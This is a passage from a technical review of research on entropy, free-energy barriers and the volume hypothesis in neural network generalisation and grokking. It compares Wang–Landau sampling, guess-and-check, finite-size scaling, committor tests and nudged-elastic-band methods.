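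Test accuracy has a different problem. It counts correct answers, so it stays constant under almost every small change to the parameters and then jumps. Its gradient is zero nearly everywhere and gives the dynamics nothing to follow, so researchers use a smoothed accuracy instead. For example, let m be the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any other answer. Ordinary accuracy awards 1 if m is positive and 0 if it is negative. A smooth version could award

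1 / (1 + exp(−m/s)),

where s sets the width of the transition. If s is 0.1, a correct answer with a margin of 0.5 counts as 0.993, but one with a margin of 0.01 counts as only 0.52. A network that classifies everything correctly by small margins can therefore look mediocre. Reducing s makes this less of a problem but makes the forces more abrupt.

### High-entropy networks compared with trained ones

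*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Ge Zhang, 2022) used Wang–Landau Monte Carlo on a small network that classified points arranged in spirals, and found that entropy favours generalisation. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to arithmetic, tabular data, image recognition and language modelling, using both forms of the algorithm on networks with between 116 and 1,005,001 parameters. It estimated the entropy at each combination of training loss and test performance, then compared the highest-entropy networks at a given loss with the results of ordinary training.

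The high-entropy networks generally did better on test data than networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters using small random batches of examples. The researchers call this the high-entropy advantage and conclude that, at low training loss, solutions that generalise take up more of parameter space than those that do not.

They also checked the result on MNIST with plain molecular dynamics, which is not guided by the entropy estimate. The expected test accuracy was 0.76, compared with 0.68 for SGD. This is good evidence that the advantage is not just an error in the Wang–Landau estimate. But both accuracies are low for MNIST, where networks trained on the full dataset easily exceed 0.97, so it is unclear whether the advantage would persist where ordinary training works well.

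The advantage was larger in narrow networks, a result also emphasised in the abstract of the journal version, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026). In one example it vanished when the layers were 1,000 units wide, though high-entropy networks of that width may still generalise as well as trained ones. Zhang, Shang and colleagues have since applied the same algorithm to grokking in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025).

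### The volume hypothesis

These findings support the volume hypothesis, which says that among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy much more volume than those that generalise badly. If this is true, training is more likely to reach a solution that generalises even without a bias towards such solutions. Chiang and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as an alternative to the common view that SGD itself is biased towards solutions that generalise. The hypothesis concerns the total volume at each level of test accuracy, whereas Scherlis and Belrose measured the region around a single network. Many small basins that generalise could together occupy more volume than one large basin that memorises.

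Chiang and colleagues tested the hypothesis by guess-and-check. They repeatedly drew all the weights at random and kept each network that classified every training example correctly. These networks are a fair sample of all those that fit the data, so the method needs no density estimate and cannot get stuck behind a barrier. They reported that the sampled networks generalised about as well as SGD-trained networks with the same normalised loss, which corrects for the overall size of the weights.

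Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in this comparison. Chiang and colleagues started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Such large weights produce large output scores, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network gets all its training examples right. The gradients then almost disappear and training effectively stops.

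Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 networks by each method:

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | 82.8% |
| SGD from weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD from a better starting range | 96.3% |

When they trained the guessed networks further with SGD, nearly all of them improved, even though these networks already fitted every example. They conclude that the solutions that generalise best occupy only a small part of the total solution volume.

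They also varied the width and depth of the networks. Wider networks generalised better after SGD, but guess-and-check gave similar accuracy at almost every width. This might explain why the high-entropy advantage disappeared in wide networks, since SGD's accuracy would rise to match that of the typical solution as width increased. Adding layers made the guessed networks worse, while the SGD-trained networks either got worse too or stayed about the same.

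The fraction of guesses that pass is the share of parameter space that fits the data, so minus its logarithm is a free energy. This free energy stayed about the same as the networks became wider and rose as they became deeper. But the method only works for very small datasets. Random answers to 32 two-way questions are all correct about once in 4 billion tries, which is a free energy of 22 nats. For 600 images in ten classes, the odds are one in 10⁶⁰⁰, or 1,382 nats. Networks don't answer entirely at random, but the number of guesses needed still rises steeply with the size of the dataset.

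### Binary networks with up to 600 images

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the amount of training data explains the conflict. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples, while Yang and colleagues used many more. To study the range in between, Pakman and colleagues used 30, 300 and 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

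The networks had binary weights. The base network had 75,958 weights, with one convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across the image, followed by two ordinary layers. A deeper version added a second convolutional layer, and a wider one had 151,862 weights. Each Wang–Landau step typically flipped three to nine weights and then measured accuracy on the full training and test sets.

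To reduce computation, the walk was restricted to networks with at most five training errors and test accuracy within a 10-point range that included the peak of the density. Four or six walkers covered overlapping parts of this range and swapped settings. For the base network with 300 MNIST images, each of the four walkers covered about 4 points and shared half of that range with the next walker. Shifting the four curves up or down until they matched in the overlaps gave the full density. The longest calculation took 645 hours.

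Among networks with no training errors, the density falls so quickly on either side of its peak that a random draw would almost certainly land close to it. For the base MNIST network, the peak was at 28.5%, 66.6% and 75.0% for the three dataset sizes. Gradient descent on the whole training set gave 58.7%, 83.2% and 88.5%, so its lead fell from 30.2 to 16.6 to 13.5 percentage points. The leads over a random draw for all the networks, in percentage points, were:

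| Network | Gradient descent, 30 images | 300 | 600 | SGD, 30 images | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
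| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

All twelve leads fell sharply between 30 and 300 images, but four of them rose between 300 and 600. The largest rise, 4.3 points for gradient descent on the deeper MNIST network, is no bigger than the stated uncertainties in the trained accuracies, which are 5.8 and 4.3 points. The other three rises are about 1 point or less. None of the rises is clear evidence of a reversal, but they leave the trend above 300 images uncertain.

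On MNIST, gradient descent's lead grows with the number of images when measured by the ratio of test errors. A random draw of the base network makes 1.7 times as many test errors as gradient descent with 30 images, 2.0 times as many with 300, and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio is also higher at 600 images than at 30 for the deeper and wider networks, so the accuracy lead shrinks partly because both accuracies get closer to 100%. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls for all three networks, for example from 1.7 to 1.4 for the base network.

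The results also don't show the reversal that Yang and colleagues reported. Trained networks beat random draws throughout the table, by at least 5.4 points. More data might close the gap, but the two experiments differ in other ways. Pakman and colleagues, like Peleg and Hein, count every network with no training errors, however narrow its margins. Yang and colleagues compare networks at a given training loss, and a very low loss requires wide margins unless the weights are large. Peleg and Hein found that wider margins went with better generalisation in networks trained by SGD. Margins can't be the whole explanation, because networks whose SGD training stopped after one pass through the data had margins similar to the guessed networks' and still generalised better.

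Width had a different effect here too. A random draw was more accurate for the wider network than for the base network in five of the six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points, and 0.1 points less accurate in the other. Pakman and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to the particular networks and datasets.

The peak became sharper as the training set grew, in every network and on both datasets, so each point of test accuracy above or below the typical value raises the free energy by more nats. In most cases, the free energy difference between the typical solution and the one that gradient descent finds is unknown, because the trained accuracy lies outside the 10-point range. With 30 images, the trained accuracy is more than 20 points above the peak. The experiment would also have missed a second, smaller peak outside the range. It shows where most solutions are and how this changes with more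 data, but not whether memorising and generalising solutions form two separate states.

### Why a random solution might generalise

Madhow and Wang (2026) prove in *Deep lifts* that randomly drawn solutions generalise if a small network can explain the data and there are enough examples. Networks that follow the true rule occupy a fraction e^(−S) of the allowed parameter space, where S is the free energy of the rule in nats. A network that gets more than a fraction t of new examples wrong fits n random training examples with probability at most (1 − t)^n, which is less than e^(−tn). On average, then, the bad networks that fit all the training data occupy less than e^(−tn) of the space. When tn is well above S, this is much less than the space occupied by networks that follow the true rule, so the typical error of a randomly drawn solution is at most about S/n.

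To bound S, they place the small network, with width w and depth d, inside a larger one with width W and depth D. Each layer of the large network needs only about w of its neurons to carry out the rule. The W weights leading into each of these neurons must stay close to particular values, mostly zero, to shut out the spare neurons. The weights leading into the spare neurons can take any value. The rule therefore constrains roughly wWD weights instead of all W²D, and the error is at most about

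C₀ w W D ln q / n,

where C₀ is a constant and ln q is roughly the cost in nats of fixing one weight precisely enough. It grows with the depth of the small network and with the precision that the task requires.

The guarantee requires a lot of data. Suppose the large network has width 1,000 and depth 3, and the small one has width 10 and depth 2. With two inputs between −1 and 1, weights between −1 and 1, and answers that must be correct to within 0.1, the upper limit for ln q is about 39, and the bound isn't useful until n is well above 1.2 million times C₀. Networks often generalise with far fewer examples, so the theorem supports the volume hypothesis for large datasets but doesn't explain most of what researchers observe. It also fits the results of Pakman and colleagues, in which random draws did much better with more data.

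Madhow and Wang extend the theorem to training sets with some wrong labels. Their proof adds a part to the small network that produces a narrow spike at each wrongly labelled example. The combined network follows the rule and memorises the exceptions, and the larger network also contains many copies of it. This is another case of a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit sharing a single point in parameter space. The guarantee is weak because the error bound grows roughly as the width W times the fraction of wrong labels. For a network of width 1,000, the bound becomes useless when around one label in a thousand is wrong.

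### The box around the parameters

Ge Zhang defines entropy relative to the volume of the box that bounds the parameters, and Yang and colleagues also confine their parameters to a box. The choice of box can change which solutions have the most volume. Suppose the memorising region reaches the walls in 9,990 directions and the generalising region in 10,000. Doubling the width of the box adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to a region's entropy for each direction in which it reaches the walls, so the generalising region gains about 7 nats relative to the memorising one.

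The size of the box also affects what a low loss means. In a ReLU network with three weight layers and no biases, doubling all the weights multiplies the output scores by eight. With two classes, a margin of 0.5 becomes 4, and the loss on that example falls from 0.47 to 0.018, although the network still gives the same answers. A large box therefore lets almost any network that classifies the training examples correctly reach a low loss, whereas a small box limits low loss to networks that separate the classes well. Sampling at low loss in a large box is then much like guess-and-check. A small box may favour solutions that generalise, which could account for part of the disagreement between Yang and colleagues and Peleg and Hein. Repeating the MNIST comparison in boxes of several sizes would test this.

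In their account of grokking, Varma and colleagues attribute the success of the generalising circuit to its smaller parameters, which weight decay favours. A uniform prior in a box makes all weights within the limit equally likely. When there are many weights, nearly all settings in the box have a root-mean-square weight of about 0.58 times the limit. A Wang–Landau calculation in a box could therefore rank two solutions differently from training with weight decay, unless the calculation includes the weight-decay penalty.

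Some results depend little or not at all on the size of the box. Binary networks need no box because they have a finite number of settings, although restricting weights to two values is itself a strong limit. Peleg and Hein found that guess-and-check gives the same accuracy whatever the scale of the weights, because scaling a whole layer of their ReLU networks changes the scores but not the predictions. The bound of Madhow and Wang depends only on the logarithm of M, the limit on each weight. In the example above, a box ten times wider raises the amount of data needed by 23%. But the bound is an upper limit on the error of a typical solution, and the true free energy difference between two kinds of solution may depend more strongly on M.

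### Dependence on test labels

Training loss alone cannot separate memorising solutions from generalising ones, because both fit the training data. Mele and colleagues computed the density of states as a function of training error alone, so it contains no information about generalisation. Adding test accuracy as a second variable solves this problem, but requires a large set of labelled examples that the network has not trained on. In the molecular dynamics version, the gradient of the smoothed test accuracy even helps move the parameters.

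The method can therefore help explain why one kind of solution is more common, but without test labels it can't show which kind a network has found. Pakman and colleagues raise a related objection to the volume hypothesis. Whether a solution generalises depends on the examples used to judge it, so its volume is not a property of the network and the training set alone. They think the more basic explanation is a bias towards simple functions, which are the functions that many parameter settings produce.

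A network can also reach high test accuracy without learning the rule. The Wang–Landau walk is designed to visit rare combinations of training loss and test accuracy, and these can include networks that fit the test examples by accident or have in effect memorised them too. This should matter little near the peak with 10,000 test images, as in the experiments of Pakman and colleagues. It could matter more with a small test set, especially at high accuracies that few solutions reach. Researchers could check by scoring the sampled networks on a third set of labelled examples not used in the walk. This check is harder for modular addition, because the training and test pairs together often make up the entire table.

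## Testing for a free energy barrier in a small transformer

Researchers disagree about whether a network has to cross a free energy barrier when it groks. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derived two free energy minima with a barrier between them. Zhang and colleagues, in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, mapped the entropy of a one-layer transformer by Wang–Landau sampling and found no barrier. The two papers study different networks and data. They also plot free energy against different quantities, which probably matters more, because whether a barrier is visible can depend on the collective variable used.

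### Two minima for each neuron

In a first-order phase transition, such as the boiling of water, two states each have their own free energy minimum, and the less stable state becomes the more stable one. Rubin and colleagues looked for such a transition as training noise falls or the number of examples grows, not as training time passes. They assume Langevin dynamics with weight decay, run until the parameters reach their equilibrium distribution, so the outcome depends only on free energies and not on where training started.

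One of their two models is the kind of quadratic network for addition modulo a prime p that Cullen and colleagues also studied, in which each hidden neuron squares the sum of one weight for each number. In outline, the derivation is:

1. Make the hidden layer very wide and the output weights small. Each hidden neuron then behaves like an independent draw from a single distribution, and the other neurons affect it only through the error that the whole network still makes.
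2. Take minus the logarithm of that distribution, which is the free energy of one neuron's weights. It contains a cost for large weights, which comes from weight decay, and a benefit for weights that reduce the remaining error.
3. Write the neuron's weights as a sum of waves. Let Φ be the squared strength of one frequency in the weights for the first number, and Ψ the same for the second number. The symmetry of modular addition, together with a conveniently chosen extra penalty on very large weights, makes the frequencies independent of one another.
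4. Look for minima. They all lie at Φ = Ψ, where the free energy is proportional to

p × (Φ − ua²Φ² + γΦ³/3).

Here a is the share of the target the network still gets wrong, u rises as the noise falls, and γ is the strength of the extra penalty.

The first term is the penalty on the weights. The benefit is proportional to the product ΦΨ, because a neuron helps only if both halves of its weights carry the same frequency. For a weak wave, the penalty therefore exceeds the benefit, and the curve rises from its minimum at Φ = 0. At larger Φ, the benefit grows faster than the penalty, and the curve falls to a second minimum before the last term makes it rise again. The two minima are equally deep when ua² = 2√(γ/3), and the height of the barrier between them is proportional to p.

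As neurons move to the second minimum, the error a shrinks, which lowers ua² and makes the move less favourable for the remaining neurons. Both minima therefore stay almost equally deep over a range of noise levels, and each holds some of the neurons, much as droplets and vapour coexist in a closed container. In the numerical solution for p = 401, this mixed phase extends from a noise variance of about 0.227 to about 0.175, and a falls by about 30% across that range.

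The other model learns a target with a linear and a cubic part, both of which depend on a single direction in the input space. The collective variable is the overlap between a neuron's weights and that direction. Rubin and colleagues trained ensembles of 200 networks and counted how many neurons had each overlap. The smallest networks had 700 hidden neurons and 150 inputs, and were trained on 3,000 examples. The theory predicts that, once the noise variance falls below about 0.18, some neurons have overlaps near 1 or −1 while others stay near 0. The measured curves were closer to the predicted ones in larger networks, and the discrepancies were largest near the transition.

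In this theory, the barrier separates two states of a single neuron, and the neurons in a network can switch between them one at a time. Each switch makes the next one less favourable. The free energy of the whole network, plotted against the fraction of neurons that have switched, should therefore have one minimum rather than two, even though each neuron has to cross a barrier to switch.

The theory also has no memorising solution, because it replaces sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs. A neuron in the first minimum has neither learned the useful feature nor memorised anything. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that the averaging removes the gap between training and test error. They report that the same feature learning occurs with finite datasets, where the gap does appear, but the calculation does not compare memorising and generalising basins.

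### Mapping the entropy of a transformer

Zhang and colleagues took the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had analysed and reduced the prime to 67 to make the sampling cheaper. They chose three tasks of increasing difficulty:

- x + y mod 67, which the network learns easily, though test accuracy lags behind training accuracy;
- x² + y mod 67, which it learns after a longer delay;
- x³ + xy² + y mod 67, which it never learns to answer for unseen pairs.

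Each task has 4,489 pairs, half for training and half for testing. Ordinary training took 10,000 steps with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and used the whole training set at every step.

The sampler was the molecular dynamics form of the Wang–Landau algorithm, with the logarithm of the training loss and a smoothed test accuracy as its two variables. Reflecting walls, set separately for different layers, kept the parameters within roughly the range that ordinary training reaches. Most of parameter space has a high training loss, so an extra force pushed the sampler towards lower loss, and the program subtracted the effect of this force at the end. Eight walkers ran in parallel, and the program averaged their estimates every 100,000 updates.

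The three maps took 60, 80 and 20 million updates. Zhang and colleagues stopped each run when the map showed no substantial further change. This is a weak criterion because the update factor falls as 1/t late in the run, so the map changes more and more slowly even if it is wrong. The eight walkers shared one estimate, so they were not eight independent checks. The paper gives no error bars for the entropy, and it is hard to say how small a dip the maps could have resolved.

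For the first two tasks, ordinary training traces an L on the map. The training loss falls while test accuracy stays low, and then test accuracy rises while the training loss stays low. Along this second stretch, the entropy doesn't dip and the training loss doesn't rise, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that grokking crosses no free energy barrier. They repeated the calculation with test loss in place of test accuracy and again found a single connected region of high entropy.

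They also compared the trained networks with the networks of highest entropy at the same training loss. The highest-entropy networks generalised better, and the gap was very large for x² + y. On the third task, the highest-entropy networks also failed to generalise, although the map contained some networks with about 20% test accuracy, compared with 1.5% for guessing.

Zhang and colleagues also argue against a first-order transition because the test accuracy with the highest entropy changes smoothly as the training loss falls, whereas it should jump at such a transition. This argument is weaker against Rubin and colleagues than it seems. In their mixed phase, neurons switch a few at a time, and the network's error falls continuously, with a kink at each end of the phase. The weights of a single neuron jump when it switches, but a map of training loss and test accuracy does not show this.

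| | Rubin and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Two layers | One-layer transformer |
| Data | Random inputs with a partly cubic target; all pairs for modular addition | Half of all pairs modulo 67 |
| Training | Langevin dynamics, run to equilibrium | AdamW for 10,000 steps |
| Free energy plotted against | One neuron's match to a useful feature | The whole network's training loss and test accuracy |
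| Result | Two minima with a barrier | No barrier |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the different architecture and data probably explain the disagreement, and note that their set-up is closer to the one in which Power and colleagues discovered grokking.

### The same task at a fixed weight norm

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. Ziming Liu and colleagues found in 2022 that grokking largely disappears if training keeps the norm within a suitable range. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the addition task with transformers of three widths, rescaling the weights to a norm of 30 after every step. Test accuracy then rose without the long delay, and the training path ran just below the curve of highest entropy. They take this as support for their view that a network groks only if training has moved it far from equilibrium.

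The new maps also contained no networks that memorised severely. This suggests that such networks need a norm other than 30, which fits Varma and colleagues' finding that memorising takes larger parameters. If so, the norm helps to separate the two kinds of solution, but the original maps average over it. They also leave out the weight decay that ordinary training used.

### The glass analogy

If there is no barrier, something else has to explain why grokking takes so long. Zhang and colleagues compare it to glass. A liquid that cools slowly can crystallise. If it cools fast, its molecules lose their mobility first, and it becomes a glass, a disordered solid that moves very slowly towards a more stable arrangement. In the analogy, the training loss is the energy and the optimiser does the cooling. AdamW reduces the loss so quickly that the network gets stuck in a memorising solution, where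 the gradients are tiny. It then moves only slowly towards the generalising solutions, which have higher entropy.

Glass is an odd comparison for a process without barriers. *The Glass Transition* (2026) describes an influential line of theory, going back to Goldstein, in which a cold liquid relaxes by activated transitions, where random motion carries it over one barrier after another between nearby minima. A relaxing network might likewise cross many small barriers that the entropy map averages over. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the properties that would identify a glass, such as how the relaxation time depends on temperature, and they list quantitative comparisons with real glasses as future work.

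Their training method is better evidence for their conclusion than the analogy. AdamW on the full training set involves no random noise after initialisation, so a network that moves from memorising to generalising can't have relied on noise to cross a barrier. The training rule must have pushed it along the whole path. This argument isn't conclusive, because AdamW takes large steps and can cross a low loss barrier. It also doesn't apply to training with noise, where a scarcity of suitable parameter settings can hinder the transition even if the loss never rises.

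### WanD

Zhang and colleagues also built an optimiser, WanD, from the same sampling method. Its basic version uses training loss as the only variable and does not use test accuracy. A built-in bias favours low loss, and friction and random kicks keep the parameters moving at a constant temperature.

On modular addition, WanD generalised after about 2,000 steps, as AdamW did, but its test accuracy did not lag far behind its training accuracy. A thousand steps took 50 seconds with WanD and 72 with AdamW. The weight norm kept growing and reached about 175, almost six times the value that had suppressed grokking in the other experiment. Generalisation therefore does not require a small norm, which counts against the theory that grokking is simply the slow shrinking of the weights to the right size. This result is still consistent with the finding that AdamW with weight decay reaches generalising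 solutions of low norm.

WanD is sensitive to its learning rate, temperature and friction, and it becomes unstable as the network approaches full generalisation. To reduce the instability, Zhang and colleagues blended its updates with those of AdamW. With half the data, the blend learned x² + y almost three times as fast as AdamW alone. But the proportions of the blend depended on the current test accuracy, which an ordinary optimiser would not have.

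We can't tell from WanD's speed whether there is a barrier. Random kicks and a push away from loss values it has already visited would help a network drifting slowly across a plateau, but chemists use the same combination in metadynamics to get molecules over barriers.

### A flat map with a barrier behind it

The entropy map does not show whether the parameter settings with a given loss and test accuracy are connected. A toy potential with two coordinates illustrates the problem. Let x, from 0 to 1, stand for test accuracy, and let y, from 0 to 10, stand for everything the map leaves out. The loss is zero in two regions and high everywhere else:

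- The memorising region starts at y = 1. Its width in the y direction is 1 for x below 0.4, and shrinks steadily to 0 at x = 0.6.
- The generalising region starts at y = 8. Its width is 0 for x below 0.4, and grows steadily to 1 at x = 0.6.

The two widths add up to 1 at every value of x, so the zero-loss settings have a total width of 1 and the high-loss settings a total width of 9. A map over loss and x is therefore flat in x, and so is the free energy F(x) at any temperature. But the two regions do not touch. If the high loss corresponds to 20 nats, a system leaving the memorising region has to cross a wide stretch where each setting is about 500 million times less probable than a zero-loss setting. The free energy plotted against y has a hump of about 19 nats.

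A perfectly accurate Wang–Landau calculation would produce the same flat map. The walk spends much of its time at high loss, so it moves easily between the two regions and measures both correctly. The barrier would slow only a system that has to stay at low loss.

The toy example depends on the overlap between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6, where both regions contribute. For a transformer, the equivalent overlap would consist of networks with intermediate test accuracy. Some would be memorising networks that happen to answer a fair number of unseen pairs, and others would be generalising networks with a damaged mechanism. If neither kind were common, the map would show a dip. Zhang and colleagues' result makes a dip unlikely for their tasks, but the two kinds could still be disconnected.

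There is evidence that the map groups different networks together. In the runs of Nanda and colleagues, the rotation mechanism grew while both losses stayed flat. A network that had just memorised its examples and one that was close to grokking would therefore occupy almost the same point on the map, even if it used test loss instead of test accuracy. The theory of Rubin and colleagues gives another example, because the free energy curve for the fraction of switched neurons is smooth and doesn't show the barrier that each neuron crosses.

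Krivov and Karplus (2004), in *Hidden complexity of free energy surfaces for peptide (protein) folding*, warn that projecting a surface onto one or two variables makes it relatively smooth and can mask its real complexity. Even without a hidden coordinate, the height of a barrier depends on how one measures progress. *Pathways to self-organization* (2016) gives an example in which stretching the axis turns a curve with two minima and a barrier between them into one with a single minimum and no barrier. Such stretching probably has only a minor effect here, because it changes the free energy by the logarithm of the stretching factor. Removing a barrier of 20 nats would require a factor of almost 500 million.

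### Committors

A chemist who suspected a hidden barrier would next compute committors. The committor of a configuration is the probability that a simulation started there reaches one state before the other. In principle, it can be found by solving a differential equation, but Li, Lin and Ren (2019) point out in *Computing Committor Functions for the Study of Rare Events Using Deep Learning* that conventional solvers fail even for molecules of two or three atoms. The practical alternative is to start many short simulations from the same configuration and count how many reach each state first.

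This gives a direct test of a collective variable. The test is to estimate the committor of each of many configurations that all have the variable's value at the top of the supposed barrier. If the variable describes the transition well, the estimates cluster around ½, as *Solvent reaction coordinate for an SN2 reaction* (2020) explains. If it leaves out another relevant coordinate, many configurations are already committed to one side, and the estimates cluster near 0 and 1.

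A small error in the variable can spoil the result. *Accelerating Molecular Dynamics through Informed Resetting* (2024) ran the test on a two-dimensional model potential, with 1,000 configurations and 100 simulations from each. For the correct coordinate, the histogram had one peak at 0.5. Rotating the coordinate by only 3 degrees produced two peaks, near 0 and 1. The toy potential above would also give two peaks. At x = 0.5, half of the zero-loss settings lie in each region, so the committors average ½ although hardly any setting has a committor close to ½.

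For the transformer, the test could go like this:

1. Take networks from the Wang–Landau walk with low training loss and a test accuracy of about 50%.
2. Continue training each one many times with different random noise. Full-batch AdamW would not do, because every repeat would end in the same place.
3. Record whether test accuracy first falls below, say, 5% or rises above 95%, with training accuracy still near 100%.
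4. Plot the histogram of the results. With 100 repeats per network, chance alone spreads the estimates by about 0.05 around a true value of ½.

Two peaks would mean that test accuracy leaves out something important. One peak near ½ would make the flat map much more convincing. If nearly every network goes on to generalise, including those that start in the memorising corner, then the memorising solution would not be metastable, which is what Zhang and colleagues believe.

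The outcomes of such runs could also help find the missing coordinate. Töpfer, Lazzeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction*, did this for retinal, a light-sensitive molecule that can twist around one of its double bonds. The twist angle is the obvious variable, and it separates the start and end states cleanly but describes the crossing badly. They generated 32,727 short paths, about 9% of which connected the two states, and trained a neural network to predict the committor from the molecule's shape. They found that four angles around the bond mattered, and that the real paths followed an S-shaped route that the free energy surface did not predict.

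Test accuracy may have the same limitation as the twist angle, because it distinguishes the two kinds of solution but may not describe how the network moves from one to the other. One could fit a transformer's committor as a function of the weight norm and the strengths of the frequencies that Nanda and colleagues identified. With AdamW, the network's state would have to include the optimiser's running averages, because they affect how the weights change next.

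Until someone runs such a test, the maps show only that, at low training loss and within the chosen walls, networks that generalise on the two learnable tasks have more total volume than those that memorise, and that networks of intermediate accuracy are not rare. They do not rule out every barrier. The result may also be specific to these tasks and this transformer, because *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measured a barrier in a different network, which had 170 parameters.

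### Varying the size of the problem

Physicists also identify a phase transition by how it changes with the size of the system. A true transition looks gradual in a small system and sharpens as the system grows. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to modular addition in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They used the prime p as the system size and the fraction f of pairs used for training as the control parameter, and kept a two-layer transformer fixed throughout.

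They measured how concentrated the network's internal activity is, rather than its test accuracy. They recorded the hidden activations on unseen pairs and found the directions in which these vary most. Their order parameter m is the logarithm of the ratio of the variance in the top five directions to the variance in all the others. It rises when a few waves replace a diffuse pattern. The first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions, with 50 random seeds for each combination. A follow-up used six primes up to 397 and training fractions from 0.36 to 0.46.

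The main diagnostic is a ratio of averages over seeds,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²).

At a true transition, the curves of U against f for different sizes should cross at about the same fraction. They crossed near 0.39 in the first sweep and near 0.42 in the follow-up, where the crossings lay closer together. The variation between seeds also peaked near the boundary, and the peak kept growing with p. Bi and colleagues compared a power law, in which the peak grows without limit, with a curve that levels off, as it would if the change stayed gradual at any size. The power law fitted better by 16.8 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models. A lead of 10 counts as strong. But the follow-up has only six sizes, and a different curve that levels off might fit better than the one they tried.

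Whether the transition is first-order remains open. If it were, networks near the boundary should fall into two separate groups. For the two largest primes, U dipped below zero, which can be a sign of two such groups, but the values of m showed no sign of them. The dip is also weak evidence because U is zero when m follows a bell curve centred on zero, the value m takes when the top five directions hold exactly half of the variance. A few outlying seeds would then be enough to make U negative.

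Each run lasted at most 40,000 steps, and networks generalise more slowly with less data. Some networks below the boundary might have generalised with more time, so the boundary may partly reflect the length of training. Bi and colleagues argue that the shared crossings fit a phase transition better than a general glass-like slowdown. Longer runs would test this, since a boundary caused by slow training should move to smaller data fractions.

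A first-order transition near f = 0.4 could also be compatible with the flat map at f = 0.5, because barriers typically shrink as a system moves further past the transition. In the formula of Rubin and colleagues, the hump gets lower as ua² rises. If the boundary in Zhang and colleagues' transformer is at a similar value of f, their training sets were well past it, and a map at 40% of the pairs would be more likely to show a barrier.

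### Comparing independently trained networks

The glass analogy implies many different memorising states, because rapid cooling should trap each network in a different one. To look for them, one can train several networks on the same data from different random starts and measure how similar they become. Physicists use this kind of similarity, called the overlap between copies or replicas, to study disordered magnets called spin glasses. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, Opus and Lu (2026) trained 64 networks on addition modulo 113 to find out whether the distribution of overlaps changes shape when networks grok.

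The experiment used 16 networks for each of three fractions of the data, and 16 more trained on random labels as a control. Within 40,000 epochs, none of the networks trained on 25% of the pairs grokked, while 11 of those trained on 30% did, as did all 16 trained on 40%. Each fraction used a different random selection of pairs, so the effect of the fraction can't be separated from that of the selection. Only the 40% group had enough networks for the planned comparison.

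The comparison of weights failed because the program aligned the networks incorrectly. Before comparing two networks, it had to reorder the hidden units of one to match the other. It reordered the weights but not the biases, the constants added to each unit's input. This changed the function the network computed, which the reordering was supposed to preserve. Opus and Lu report the outcome as undetermined. The spread of the overlaps grew by a factor of about 5.6 when the networks grokked, but the faulty alignment may have contributed to this. Their test for several separate groups had no power to detect differences of the size they simulated.

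The comparison of the networks' predictions did not depend on the alignment. Before grokking, two networks gave the same answer to only 2.3% of the unseen pairs on average. Afterwards they agreed on all of them, because each had perfect test accuracy. The low agreement before grokking shows that networks trained on identical examples memorise them in very different ways, so memorisation is a large collection of solutions that behave differently rather than a single state. A free energy for "the memorising state" has to sum over all of these solutions, while the barrier for a particular network depends on which solution it is in.

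## Finding paths and barriers between two trained networks

An entropy map pools all networks with the same loss and accuracy, so it does not show what lies between two particular networks. A more direct approach is to look for a path through parameter space from one trained network to another. A straight line is usually a poor path, because the networks along it tend to have a high loss even when both ends are well trained. Chemists have the same problem with molecules and solve it by using a curved path.

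### The nudged elastic band

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, applied a chemists' method called the nudged elastic band to image classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Place a few intermediate networks, called pivots, at equal distances on the straight line between the two trained networks.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at each pivot and remove the part that points along the path. Otherwise the pivots would slide down towards the two ends and leave the pass uncovered.
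3. Move each pivot downhill in the remaining directions.
4. Space the pivots evenly again. The original method does this with springs that act only along the path.
5. After one or two thousand rounds of steps 2 to 4, measure the loss between neighbouring pivots, and add a pivot wherever it is much higher than the two neighbours suggest.
6. Repeat from step 2, with smaller moves in the later cycles.

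Finding one path takes about as much computation as training the network once. The peak loss on that path is only an upper bound on the lowest peak possible, because another path may have a lower one. If the path from network A to network C had a high peak, Draxler and colleagues could replace it with a detour through a third network, B. The detour's peak loss is the higher of the peaks on its two parts, A to B and B to C.

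They trained ten networks of each type from different random starts on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The deeper types, ResNets and DenseNets, have shortcut connections between layers. Some of the averages were:

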